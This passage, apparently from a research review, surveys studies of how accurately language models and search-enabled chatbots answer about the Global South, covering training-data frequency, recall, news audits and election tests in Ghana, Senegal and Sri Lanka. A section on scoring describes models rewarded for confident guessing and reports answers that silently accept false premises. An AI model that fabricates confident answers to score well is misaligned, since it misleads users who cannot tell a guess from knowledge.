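The false answer gets the best scores. Bhagat and colleagues tried to check the places named in answers by measuring how far each was from the town asked about, but gave up because some names, such as the Himalayas, cover a huge area and others belong to several places. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) avoids rewarding invented detail by comparing generated stories with authentic texts from three Indian oral and literary traditions, which is possible only where such texts exist.

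Stories can also be generic despite local details. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) found that stories about people of different nationalities largely followed the same templates. A model that adds a local dish to a standard plot would score well on word rarity. The hardship result is harder to interpret because poverty is more common in Niger than in Canada, so some difference is realistic, and the researchers had no stories by local writers to show how much.

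People who know a place can tell these problems apart. For *TALES* (2025), Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues recruited 108 people from 71 regions of India to mark errors in 540 stories by six models, and they found at least one error in 88% of the stories. One story from an earlier stage of the project got a specific detail wrong when it described *khakhra*, a ready-to-eat Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast. The study's categories separate clichés and oversimplification from factual errors, but they also include spelling mistakes and plot holes, so the 88% overstates how many stories misrepresent a culture.

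The researchers then turned the marked errors into direct questions. Models answered 76.9% of them correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages, so they often had the right information but did not use it when writing a story. A model's score on short factual questions may therefore overstate the accuracy of its longer answers.

Checking every place a model names is laborious but possible. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) audited five models' restaurant recommendations for 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities, and found that the models invented some restaurants and overlooked many real ones. The same audit would be harder in Lagos or Dhaka, where many small restaurants have no online listing to check against.

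## Studies of training data and recall: where the gap comes from

Bhagat and colleagues found that models gave more distinctive travel advice for countries mentioned more often in the Pile. This correlation can't show that a shortage of text caused the generic advice, because countries that people write little about differ from the rest in many other ways. Researchers have proposed several causes of the gap, some with better evidence than others. Experiments show that models often fail to recall facts they have stored, though the main experiment used only facts from Wikipedia. The evidence on how often a fact appears in training, which regions the training text covers, and transfer from English is correlational. The claim that models miss official figures because those figures are in tables is untested, and the claim that scoring teaches models to guess rests on an argument about incentives.

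### How often a fact appears in the training text

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. A program looked up each reference in research catalogues and scored how well its details matched a real work. The researchers multiplied this score by another for relevance to the topic to get a result between 0 and 1. Smith co-founded the service that did the checking, but its ratings matched those of human reviewers 94.4% of the time, and it never accepted an invented reference as real.

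Most developers don't disclose their training text. The researchers therefore estimated how often each topic appears in it from the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. They fitted a curve to the scores of 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 × log₁₀(P) + 0.46 × log₁₀(S) − 5.19

S is the number of works on the topic. P is the number of parameters, evidently in billions, because no other common unit gives sensible scores. Climate change has about 1.2 million works, so for a model with 405 billion parameters z is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, and the score is 0.81. The same calculation gives these scores for other cases:

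| Model size (parameters) | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 to z, while having ten times as many works on a topic adds 0.46. By this formula, a topic would need about 1,600 times as many works to gain as much as it does from a tenfold larger model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on the more obscure topic of rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that, through size alone, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 there. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and both figures are far larger than the models the curve covers.

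Where recall is weakest, models produce formulaic references. Eight of the nine political science references from the smallest Llama model were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model listed an author called Smith on all 24 topics.

Model size explained 42% of the variation in scores and the number of works another 18%, leaving 40% unexplained. Models of the same size but different training had scores that differed by up to 0.23. The number of works is also an imperfect measure of frequency, as the researchers acknowledge, because it affects how many correct answers exist. A model can name any ten of 1.2 million works on climate change but has only 32 to choose from on rural school dropout. The topics differ in how specialised they are rather than in which country they concern, so the study supports the frequency explanation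 for countries only indirectly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied OLMo-7B, a small open model whose developers published its training text. This let them directly count the documents that contain both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", for 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93.

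A correlation that high must describe groups of facts with similar counts, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Counts predict individual answers much less well. For each language, the researchers chose the number of documents that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In English this cut-off was 108 documents, and it correctly classified 82% of the answers. But the model got about 80% of the English facts right, so predicting "right" every time would have done almost as well.

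*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why models get rare facts wrong. It shows that when a model can't work out facts from a pattern, as with birthdays, its error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. This result applies to the first stage of training, before developers teach the model to behave as a chatbot. A figure that appears in only one survey report is a similar case, although a model can roughly estimate a fertility rate from neighbouring countries or earlier years. That estimate would still fail a test that accepts only rounding differences.

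Neither frequency study changed how often a fact appeared in the training data and then retrained the model. Both teams say a causal claim would require that experiment.

### Whose text the training data contains

African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a collection of web text in languages other than English, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). That is at most about 23 million of its more than 4 billion documents, compared with 605 million in Russian and 332 million in French. Of the 341 active Wikipedias, 53 are in African languages.

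These figures help explain the language effect but explain little of the knowledge effect. Many Africans write online in English, French, Arabic or Portuguese, and how well a model answers an English question about Ghana depends mainly on how much English text is about Ghana. Counts of country names in a training collection, like the one Bhagat and colleagues used, measure this more closely.

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) traced the organisations that created AI datasets and found that those in Africa or South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the tokens (words or parts of words) or hours of recording. This widely repeated figure is easy to misread because it is based on where the creators have their headquarters, not what the text is about. A Californian company's dataset of Kenyan newspapers would not count as African. The audit's comparison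 by continent also groups South Asia with China, one of the largest sources, so it can't show how little comes from Pakistan or Bangladesh.

Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, cite the same audit as showing that less than 0.2% of data originates in South America. They also report that about 2% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, are in Portuguese, and most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil. The Common Crawl figure counts pages by language rather than by place of origin, and it is a better guide to what a model might have been trained on.

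In the test by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, models did well on South American content and badly on African content, although the two regions create similarly small shares of datasets. The share of datasets created in a region therefore does not determine accuracy. The researchers attribute the gap to training text that covers Africa and Asia poorly, but they did not examine any training text. The South American questions are also few and may be easier.

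*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* offers weak support for the same explanation. It compared four models' predictions with a survey in 125 countries that asked people how many of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Depending on the model, internet access explained 8% to 24% of the variation in prediction error between countries, and GDP per person explained 11% to 27%.

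The researchers attribute the pattern to biased training data, but one of their experiments casts doubt on this. They gave the models figures for each country, such as income, average age and the share of people who were themselves willing to pay. When they attached the wrong country names to these figures, the average error changed by less than one percentage point. The models seem to have relied mainly on the figures, so a shortage of text about a country is unlikely to explain a poor prediction. Another possible reason is that opinion in some poorer countries follows those figures less closely.

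### Public figures that sit in tables

Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the form of official statistics matters more than whether they are public. Anyone can download the Nigerian survey report behind most of their questions, but its figures are in PDF tables. Training text is mostly ordinary prose, so a model may hardly absorb those figures. The researchers present this as their opinion, not as a result.

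The way developers clean web text makes the idea plausible. One rule used to clean C4, a well-known collection of web pages, deletes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, which would remove most rows of a table. Almeida and colleagues, who describe the rule in their Portuguese study, chose not to apply it, and other collections use different rules, so the rule's effect on any particular chatbot is unknown.

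However, British and American statisticians also publish their figures in tables, and models answered about half of the questions about those figures correctly. Tables can therefore explain the gap between countries only if British and American figures also reach models in other ways, such as through news articles and encyclopedias. In that case, the deeper cause is how often people repeat a figure in prose.

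The Nigerian questions can't separate the two explanations. The models did well on the 11 questions about the statistical system, which are the only ones whose answers are not numbers, but those questions may also concern better-known facts. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, giving one the survey's tables and the other the same figures rewritten as sentences. If the second copy recalled many more of the figures, that would show that format itself affects recall.

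### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall separately. They counted a fact as recalled only if a model usually answered all four plain questions about it correctly, two forwards and two backwards. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% without extended reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11–12%.

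The recall test is stricter than the storage test, which makes the gap between them look larger. But GPT-5 failed on about 17% of the facts it had stored even when the researchers asked only forwards questions, so the backwards questions do not explain the whole gap.

Rare facts were harder to recall, though models had stored nearly all of them. The researchers compared facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

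| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

This is the best experimental evidence on any of the proposed causes, because the researchers kept the fact and the model the same and changed only the prompt or whether the model reasoned. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the strongest models had failed to recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. If reasoning worked mainly by helping models guess, the two figures should be closer.

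Small models often fail because they never stored a fact, while large models more often fail to recall one they did store. The Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion.

It is unclear how far this applies to facts about the Global South, because all of those studied came from Wikipedia. Even a rarely viewed Wikipedia page may be far better represented in training text than a table in a Nigerian survey, so the 95–98% figure is weak evidence of how many Nigerian statistics the same models have stored.

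Afolabi and colleagues asked questions in Yorùbá and requested answers in English. Their test can't distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it fails to recall, because the questions were still in Yorùbá, and a model can fail to recall a stored fact even when the question is in English.

A better test would borrow the method that Calderon and colleagues used:

1. Give the model the text of the Nigerian report up to the point where a figure appears and have it continue, without extended reasoning. Do the same with the British and American sources.
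2. Ask the plain question in English, first without reasoning and then with it.
3. Repeat both steps with a model that finished training before the report came out. Any correct answers it gives are guesses, and they show how many of the other model's answers could be guesses too.

If the newer model completed the Nigerian passages but failed the questions, the problem would be recall, which reasoning or better training on how to use stored facts might improve. If it failed at both, it would probably lack the figures. For a model with published training text, researchers could also search that text for the figures.

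An experiment with currencies shows that models can also give a fact in one form but not in another. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models for the GDP per person of 148 countries in each of 112 currencies. The countries were the same for every currency, so a low score for the Eritrean nakfa can't come from ignorance of Eritrea's economy. The score was 100 minus the average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%. It averaged 63 for answers in US dollars. In the largest models it fell to 43 for the currencies of high-income countries, and lower still for those of low-income countries.

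When the researchers had the largest models reason step by step, starting with the dollar figure and then converting it, the loss almost disappeared. The models evidently had both the dollar figure and a usable exchange rate. But the longer answers cost more to produce, up to 300% more for the nakfa. The models date from 2024, and newer ones that reason by default should make this mistake less often.

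### How much models draw on English

A model that learned a fact in English could in principle use it in every language it can read. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of this in OLMo-7B, which was trained mostly on English text. They used the document cut-offs to find facts that the model got right in a language even though few documents contained them. They found 190 such facts in Greek, 296 in Chinese and 373 in Turkish, but only seven in English.

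Many of these correct answers concerned relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is in, or names that resemble the English ones, such as *Bulgaristan*, the Turkish name for Bulgaria. Some may be lucky guesses, since there are only a few continents to choose from. Languages written in the Latin alphabet benefited across a wider range of facts.

The researchers then compared how the model processed each question and its English version. At every stage of processing, a model represents a text as a long list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists indicates how alike the model treats the two texts. In every language, questions about rare facts had representations closer to those of their English versions when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. This difference appeared after roughly 50,000 of the 400,000 training steps. The finding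 fits the idea that the model answered the rare-fact questions it got right by drawing on what it had learned in English.

The representations of the wrongly answered facts also moved closer to English during training, but the model still did not learn to answer them, so being close to English was not enough. The evidence is also a correlation from one small model, and none of the 12 languages is native to South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to change the training text and measure the effect to find out when transfer works.

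If transfer works best for names, that may explain why two earlier results differ. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the Latin alphabet helped models in Swahili and Turkish, where the questions were mostly about named people and places. The Nigerian questions depend on ordinary words such as "fertility" and "household", which look different in Yorùbá and English, and the weaker models lost most of their accuracy in Yorùbá despite its Latin alphabet. Even perfect transfer would do little for Nigerian statistics, because most models could not produce the figures in English.

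### Scoring that rewards a guess

A model that lacks a fact can answer "I don't know" or make something up. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests give developers an incentive to build models that make things up. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and abstaining would score higher.

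A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, which gives developers who compete on these scores a reason to prefer models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

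Users often cannot tell from an answer alone that a model has guessed. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no sign of doubt. Models hedged more often when they were wrong, but users could not rely on hedging to spot errors, because 40.2% of the unhedged answers were also wrong. When a question left out information that the answer depended on, only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or pointed out the gap. This is a particular risk for someone in Accra who asks about tax without naming Ghana.

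The argument about incentives is persuasive, but Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules to see whether the number of invented answers changed. The best evidence that training matters is indirect. Models of similar ability from different developers vary widely in how often they abstain on questions beyond their knowledge.

Scoring helps to explain why a model that hasn't learned a figure for Chad gives a false one. It can't explain why models have learned less about Chad than about France, since the same scoring rule applies to both. Users in poorly documented countries more often ask for facts that a model lacks, and tests designed for these countries can make the guessing worse. NaijaFacts gives zero to both a refusal and an invented fertility rate, so tuning a model to score well on it would train the model to guess.

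## Audits of chatbots that search the web

Nearly all the tests so far made models answer from memory. A chatbot that searches the web can also use facts it did not learn in training, so it may be far more accurate than the same model without search.

Search also adds sources of error, because the answer depends on the search engine, on which publishers let the chatbot read their sites, and on how the developer has instructed the model to use what it finds. Researchers can't predict the product's accuracy from the model's score when it answers without search, so they have to test the whole product.

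### Two weeks of BBC news

Suzgun and colleagues ran such a test on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from six BBC services: US and Canada, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Turkish and BBC Afrique, which publishes in French for readers in Africa. Journalists at these services write their own stories instead of translating English ones. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions a day from each service's articles, in that service's language. Each question had five options, and the wrong ones were plausible near misses, such as a slightly different figure.

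Six chatbots, all with search on, answered the questions on the day the articles appeared. Over the two weeks this came to 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. Their accuracy was as follows:

| Chatbot | English (US and Canada) | French (Africa) | Hindi | All six services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 94.9% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 96.9% | 96.0% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0% | 94.3% | 88.0% | 93.7% |
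| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 90.6% | 82.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 85.7% | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 72.0% | 54.6% | 69.0% |
| Average | 91.3% | 88.9% | 79.3% | 88.1% |

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where the average was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. Without GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model that widens the gap, the average is 84% in Hindi and 95% in English.

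Some of the best chatbots had the largest relative gaps between English and Hindi. Grok 4's error rate rose from 3.1% in English to 14.0% in Hindi, and GPT-5's roughly doubled. But Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate in Hindi than GPT-5 was in English, so a Hindi speaker's choice of chatbot matters at least as much as the language.

BBC Afrique, the French service for Africa, was only 2.4 points behind the English one. That is encouraging for users in Senegal or Côte d'Ivoire, but French has plenty of text online, and not every BBC Afrique story is about Africa. One question, for example, was about the size of a Senegalese woman's land grant in nineteenth-century Florida. The BBC also publishes in several African languages, but the study covered none of them.

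### An error with a real source

On 9 February, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. In a question based on that article, GPT-5 was asked in Hindi what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The options were 5%, 7%, 10%, 12% and 15%. English-language maritime reports put the share at 10–12%. GPT-5 answered 10%, citing the Indian site Sagar Sandesh, and was marked wrong.

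This is source divergence. According to Suzgun and colleagues, the search ranked English pages above the Hindi article, and GPT-5 accurately reported the figure it found on the English pages. The model had no trouble understanding the Hindi.

The 10% answer is less clearly wrong, because the question names neither the BBC nor a year, and the two figures may count different groups of sailors. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that such answers would be defensible as general knowledge. Some of the study's "errors" are therefore disagreements between sources, but these don't fully explain the Hindi gap. They account for 38.5% of the errors in Hindi and 39.5% of those in French. If all of those answers counted as correct, accuracy would rise to about 87% in Hindi and 93% in French, and the gap between the two would shrink from about 10 points to 6.

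GPT-5's answer about flood evacuations from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir is harder to excuse. BBC Arabic reported that the authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people, but GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, possibly an earlier count, including one on a Ukrainian news site. Since 50,000 was not among the options, it chose 10,000, although 70,000 was closer.

### What goes wrong most often

Three language models sorted all 1,497 wrong answers into eight types:

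| Type of error | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant enough | 581 | 38.8% |
| Source divergence | 490 | 32.7% |
| The model had the right information but submitted a wrong or unreadable option | 137 | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the page with its own reasoning | 123 | 8.2% |
| The model attached the fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 67 | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right page | 49 | 3.3% |
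| The model mixed up dates or used old information | 27 | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

The first two types, both failures to find the right page, make up 71.5% of the errors. The chatbots rarely misread the right page, so they handle documents far better than the small models that Aggarwal and colleagues found ignoring a fact in the prompt.

The shares are approximate, because all three judges agreed on the type of only 54.5% of the errors, and on 9.4% each chose a different type. Search errors are also hard to separate from model errors, because the model decides what to search for and which results to use. Some errors come from the test format and would look different to a user. In one case GPT-5 correctly explained that India's foreign intelligence agency belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, but then submitted "Ministry of External Affairs" as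 its answer.

The Hindi questions on which search failed were often about village-level incidents, local administration or statements by people whom the English-language media rarely cover. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and chatbots do worse on those subjects in every language. Subject matter therefore explains part of the Hindi gap. The gap is smaller when questions on the same subject are compared, but it remains. In education, for instance, chatbots still did worse on Hindi questions than on those from the other five services.

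### Which sites the chatbots cite

English Wikipedia was the most cited site in the study, although five of the six services publish in other languages. It received 3.1% of the citations in answers to Hindi questions, ahead of the *Hindustan Times* (2.5%), Aaj Tak (2.2%) and India Today (2.1%). Of these three outlets, only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues argue that chatbots get Indian news largely through English-language sources and so pick up different details.

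The citation counts fit that explanation but don't prove it. A lead of 3.1% over 2.2% is narrow, and most citations went to sites further down the list. Chatbots also relied on English pages for Russian news, yet their accuracy in Russian was 89.9%. English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together accounted for 5.4% of the Russian citations, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the most cited Russian-language outlet. English sources may reduce accuracy less in Russian because the world's press covers Russia in detail, while few English pages mention a road accident in a small Indian town.

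Grok 4's results are better evidence that the search itself works less well in Hindi. It was the only chatbot that often cited the BBC, doing so 8 to 9 times a day in each of the other five services but only twice a day in Hindi. Its accuracy was 96–98% in those services and 86% in Hindi. The other chatbots cited the BBC much less or never, probably in part because it restricts AI companies from copying its pages, but they usually found the answer elsewhere.

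The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust results to the user's location, so someone asking in Hindi from Lucknow might see more Hindi pages and get better answers than the study suggests.

A link does not indicate that an answer is correct. GPT-5 included at least one link in 97.8% of its responses but ranked fifth for accuracy, behind Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked third and included at least one in 84.7%.

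### What search adds in each language

Turning search off lowered the chatbots' scores on the English questions by 31 to 46 points. Grok 4's score fell the most, as its errors rose from about one a day to 12 a day, out of 25 questions.

In Hindi, search helped least. It raised GPT-5's accuracy by 31 points in English but by only 15 in Hindi. Without search, GPT-5 scored about 58% in English and 60% in Hindi, so a test of the model alone would have found no Hindi gap. The gap appeared only when the chatbot could look things up. (Guesses and clues in the options inflate both scores, so they don't show that GPT-5 knows as much about India as about North America.)

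WorldBench found the opposite pattern, with search nearly closing the gap between countries. The World Bank publishes the same figures for every country on one well-known English-language site, while news from an Indian district may exist only on a single Hindi page that the search doesn't find.

These are also multiple-choice scores. GPT-5 scored 32 points lower in Arabic without the answer options, although that figure is based on 25 questions. If Hindi scores fell by the average of 16–17 points, the chatbots would get fewer than two-thirds of the Hindi questions right.

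### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember what they ask about, so the researchers took questions from the US and Canada service and changed one detail in each to make its premise false. For example, after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson died at 84, they asked for the birth name of "Jesse Jackson Jr.", who "has passed away at the age of 84". Jackson Jr. is his son and is alive. GPT-5 gave the son's name without mentioning the mistake.

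One audit gave four chatbots 100 altered questions each. Every question had six answer options, including one for rejecting the question, so random guessing would score about 17%. The same chatbots scored 88–96% on ordinary questions over the same days.

| Chatbot | Correct on altered questions | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
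| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Claude often flagged the mistake but still chose the wrong option, while Grok often found the right facts without mentioning the mistake. A warning may matter more to users because it gives them a reason to check.

The drop is probably larger than everyday users would see, since a language model wrote these questions to mislead. All were in English and about North American news. Nobody has tested whether false premises do more harm in Hindi, where the chatbot is less likely to find the page that would correct the user.

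### How far the BBC results carry

BBC stories are a favourable test of search because the BBC is prominent, trusted and well indexed. Chatbots would probably do worse on stories that only a district newspaper covered.

Suzgun and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to write the questions, and it also scored highest. They estimate that any advantage from this is within about one point. That advantage can't explain the Hindi gap, since Gemini 3 Flash also did worst in Hindi.

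The researchers queried the models through the developers' programming interfaces and included no details about the user. A consumer app may add its own instructions or remember where someone lives, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that details about the user can change the answer. The results also cover only two weeks in February 2026, and developers have since released newer models. Errors that come from search may persist in newer models, because even a better model can't read a page that the search engine doesn't return.

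### Whose account chatbots use on African crises

Even when an answer is accurate, its sources determine whose view of events the user gets. For *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (African Arguments), Hezron Ochiel asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity in English about conflict, hunger, displacement, disease and other humanitarian conditions in ten African countries. Ochiel sorted the 1,083 verifiable citations by the kind of organisation behind them.

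Only 60 citations, or 5.5%, were to organisations based in the country in question, while 68.8% were to United Nations agencies or other multilateral bodies. The children's agency UNICEF was cited most, followed by the refugee agency UNHCR. The five most cited organisations accounted for 40.3% of all citations.

The share of local sources varied widely between countries. Kenyan organisations accounted for 31 of the 60 local citations, and organisations in the other nine countries accounted for 29. None of the 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of the Congo came from a Congolese organisation. Sudan also had no local citations, and Somalia had one. Ochiel suggests language, publishing habits and search visibility as possible reasons, and notes that many humanitarian organisations run their regional offices from Nairobi.

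In a follow-up article, *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?* (2026), Ochiel reports that 28 of the 33 chatbot answers that cited a local organisation also cited a UN body.

Ochiel did not check whether the answers were accurate. A UN report on hunger in Chad may well be the best source available, and such reports often use data that local staff collected. Nobody can tell whether 5.5% is too low without knowing how many good local sources existed for each question. Asking only in English probably lowered the figure, especially for Congo, Chad and Burkina Faso, where organisations publish mainly in French.

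Some of the chatbots' sources also could not be recovered. ChatGPT's sources were complete for all 90 questions and showed a similar pattern, with 7.2% local and 70.9% UN or multilateral.

The consequences for a user depend on the question. Someone who wants the number of displaced people in Sudan loses little by getting it from the UN, but someone who wants to know which clinic in a town is still open needs a local source.

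### Election questions in Ghana, Senegal and Sri Lanka

Elections are a demanding test, because the rules are local and the details change each time. A wrong answer about registration can also cost someone a vote. Democracy Reporting International, an organisation that promotes democracy, has tested chatbots before or after votes in three countries of the Global South, each time with a local partner. The overall results were:

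| Country | Languages | Answers | Correct | Partly or wholly wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | English, Akan, Dagbani, Ewe, Ga | 220 | 24% | 57% | 19% |
| Senegal | French, Wolof | 140 | 21% | 50% | 29% |
| Sri Lanka | English, Sinhala, Tamil | 192 | 68% | 31% | 1% |

The figure of 50% for Senegal includes off-topic replies, and the Sri Lankan figures are averages of the four chatbots' results.

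In Democracy Reporting International's *Bots on Ballots*, testers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini 11 questions three to four weeks before Ghana's December 2024 election. The questions included how to register, when polls open and whether someone abroad can vote by post. ChatGPT answered eight correctly in English and two in Akan. None of the chatbots answered any correctly in Ga.

Claude showed the opposite pattern in two languages, answering six questions correctly in English and nine each in Akan and Dagbani. The audit does not explain why. The testers asked each question only once, so the three-answer lead could be chance, but it suggests that English is not always the safest choice.

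Gemini declined 73% of the questions, and every answer it gave was at least partly wrong. Democracy Reporting International prefers refusals, since a voter who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

Web search probably played a small part in the chatbots' answers in Ghana. The chatbots rarely linked to a source, even in English, and Claude could not yet search the web. The results describe the answers users received at the time but are a poor guide to chatbots that now search by default.

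The Senegalese audit put 14 questions to five chatbots in Wolof and French. AfricTivistes' slides, *AI Continues to Disinform Users on Electoral Questions*, report that 47% of the Wolof answers and 41% of the French ones were partly or completely wrong, and warn that the risk is greater in local languages. With 70 answers in each language, the difference is only four answers. The date of the test is uncertain, because the slides place it before the parliamentary election of November 2024 and AfricTivistes' *Bots Do Lie* (2025) places it in April 2025, five months after the election. *Bots Do Lie* also reports that none of the chatbots took recent political developments into account, which suggests that they searched badly or not at all.

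The audit of Sri Lanka's local elections took place in April 2025 and included DeepSeek in place of Claude. Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design?* found that 71.9% of answers were correct in Sinhala, 68.8% in English and 64.1% in Tamil, and calls this a clear linguistic inequality. But each language had only 64 answers, so the best and worst differ by five answers. The choice of chatbot made a larger difference, with false or misleading information in 10.4% of Gemini's answers and 35.4% of DeepSeek's.

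In the Sri Lankan audit, all four chatbots correctly explained online registration in Tamil but advised voters that they could register at regional offices too, which was not possible for this election. All four also gave outdated lists of the main candidates. DeepSeek, for instance, listed people who had stood in earlier presidential and parliamentary elections. The Election Commission's website had no current list at the time, so the chatbots pieced one together from Wikipedia, news sites and old pages. A better search engine would not have helped, and the chatbots should have said that there was no current official list.

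Chatbots were much more accurate in Sri Lanka than in Ghana, but this does not show that they know more about Sri Lanka. The questions, chatbots and grading scales differed, and developers improved their products in the months between the tests. Gemini, which had refused most questions in Ghana, answered every one in Sri Lanka.

### What newer products offer, and to whom

More recent results come mainly from the United States. CyberScoop reports that tests of two AI tools in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026 found no wrong answers, but the answers were often incomplete. ChatGPT left out some candidates for governor 88.9% of the time, and fewer than 40% of answers linked to the state's election website. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI answers, also found that accuracy had improved but replies to common voter questions were still incomplete and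 inconsistent.

Some of chatbots' accuracy on election questions may now come from official data that developers add directly. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT receives US registration rules, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with election officials. It also receives live vote counts from the Associated Press for the United States and Brazil. Elsewhere, ChatGPT relies on web search, so a voter in Accra who uses it depends on what Ghana's Electoral Commission has put online and whether the search finds it.

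The Brazilian vote counts cover only part of what a voter might ask. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, records chatbots giving false election information in Brazil in August.

There is very little evidence outside elections. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reviewed independent audits of AI systems in the Global South over the past decade. It found no fully published audit of a deployed system in Sub-Saharan Africa and three in South Asia, all in India and on face and speech recognition. The review evidently defines an audit more narrowly than this section does, since it would otherwise have counted the Ghanaian election test. For public services, the closest substitute is the World Bank researchers' comparison of 166 countries, which did not check whether the details in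 the answers were true.

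## Experiments that try to close the gap

Some researchers have changed one thing at a time, such as the documents a model can read or how they train it, and compared its accuracy before and after.

### One model with and without web search

In their test of World Bank statistics, Moayeri and colleagues ran Command, a 2023 model from Cohere, once from memory and once with web search. Search cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231. An answer with an error of 0.416 is off by a factor of about 1.7, and one with 0.231 by about 1.3. The gap between the income groups with the highest and lowest error fell from 0.15 to 0.02, about the same gap the researchers found when they grouped countries at random.

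The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of old models. Even with search, the model's error differed by at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions. The best model without search had a lower average error, 0.19, than the model with search, so in this test search narrowed the accuracy gap between rich and poor countries but did not produce the most accurate model.

### Wikipedia access that lowered accuracy

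News claims are harder to look up. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, asked models to judge 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions. Half were false claims that the news agency AFP had debunked, and half were true statements from leading newspapers in each region. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 had to label each one true, false or unclear in three setups:

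1. The model saw only the statement.
2. The model could also look up Wikipedia pages, in up to 15 steps.
3. The model received the article behind the statement, which was AFP's fact-check for a false claim and the newspaper report for a true one.

The statements came from an earlier project by the same team, *Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024). *Global-Liar* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without giving them any documents and found much lower accuracy on statements from Africa and the Middle East. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was more accurate than the June version, so an update does not always improve accuracy.

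The 2025 results are below, in per cent correct, with the models in the order GPT-4o / Claude / Llama:

| Region | Statement only | With Wikipedia | With the article |
|---|---|---|---|
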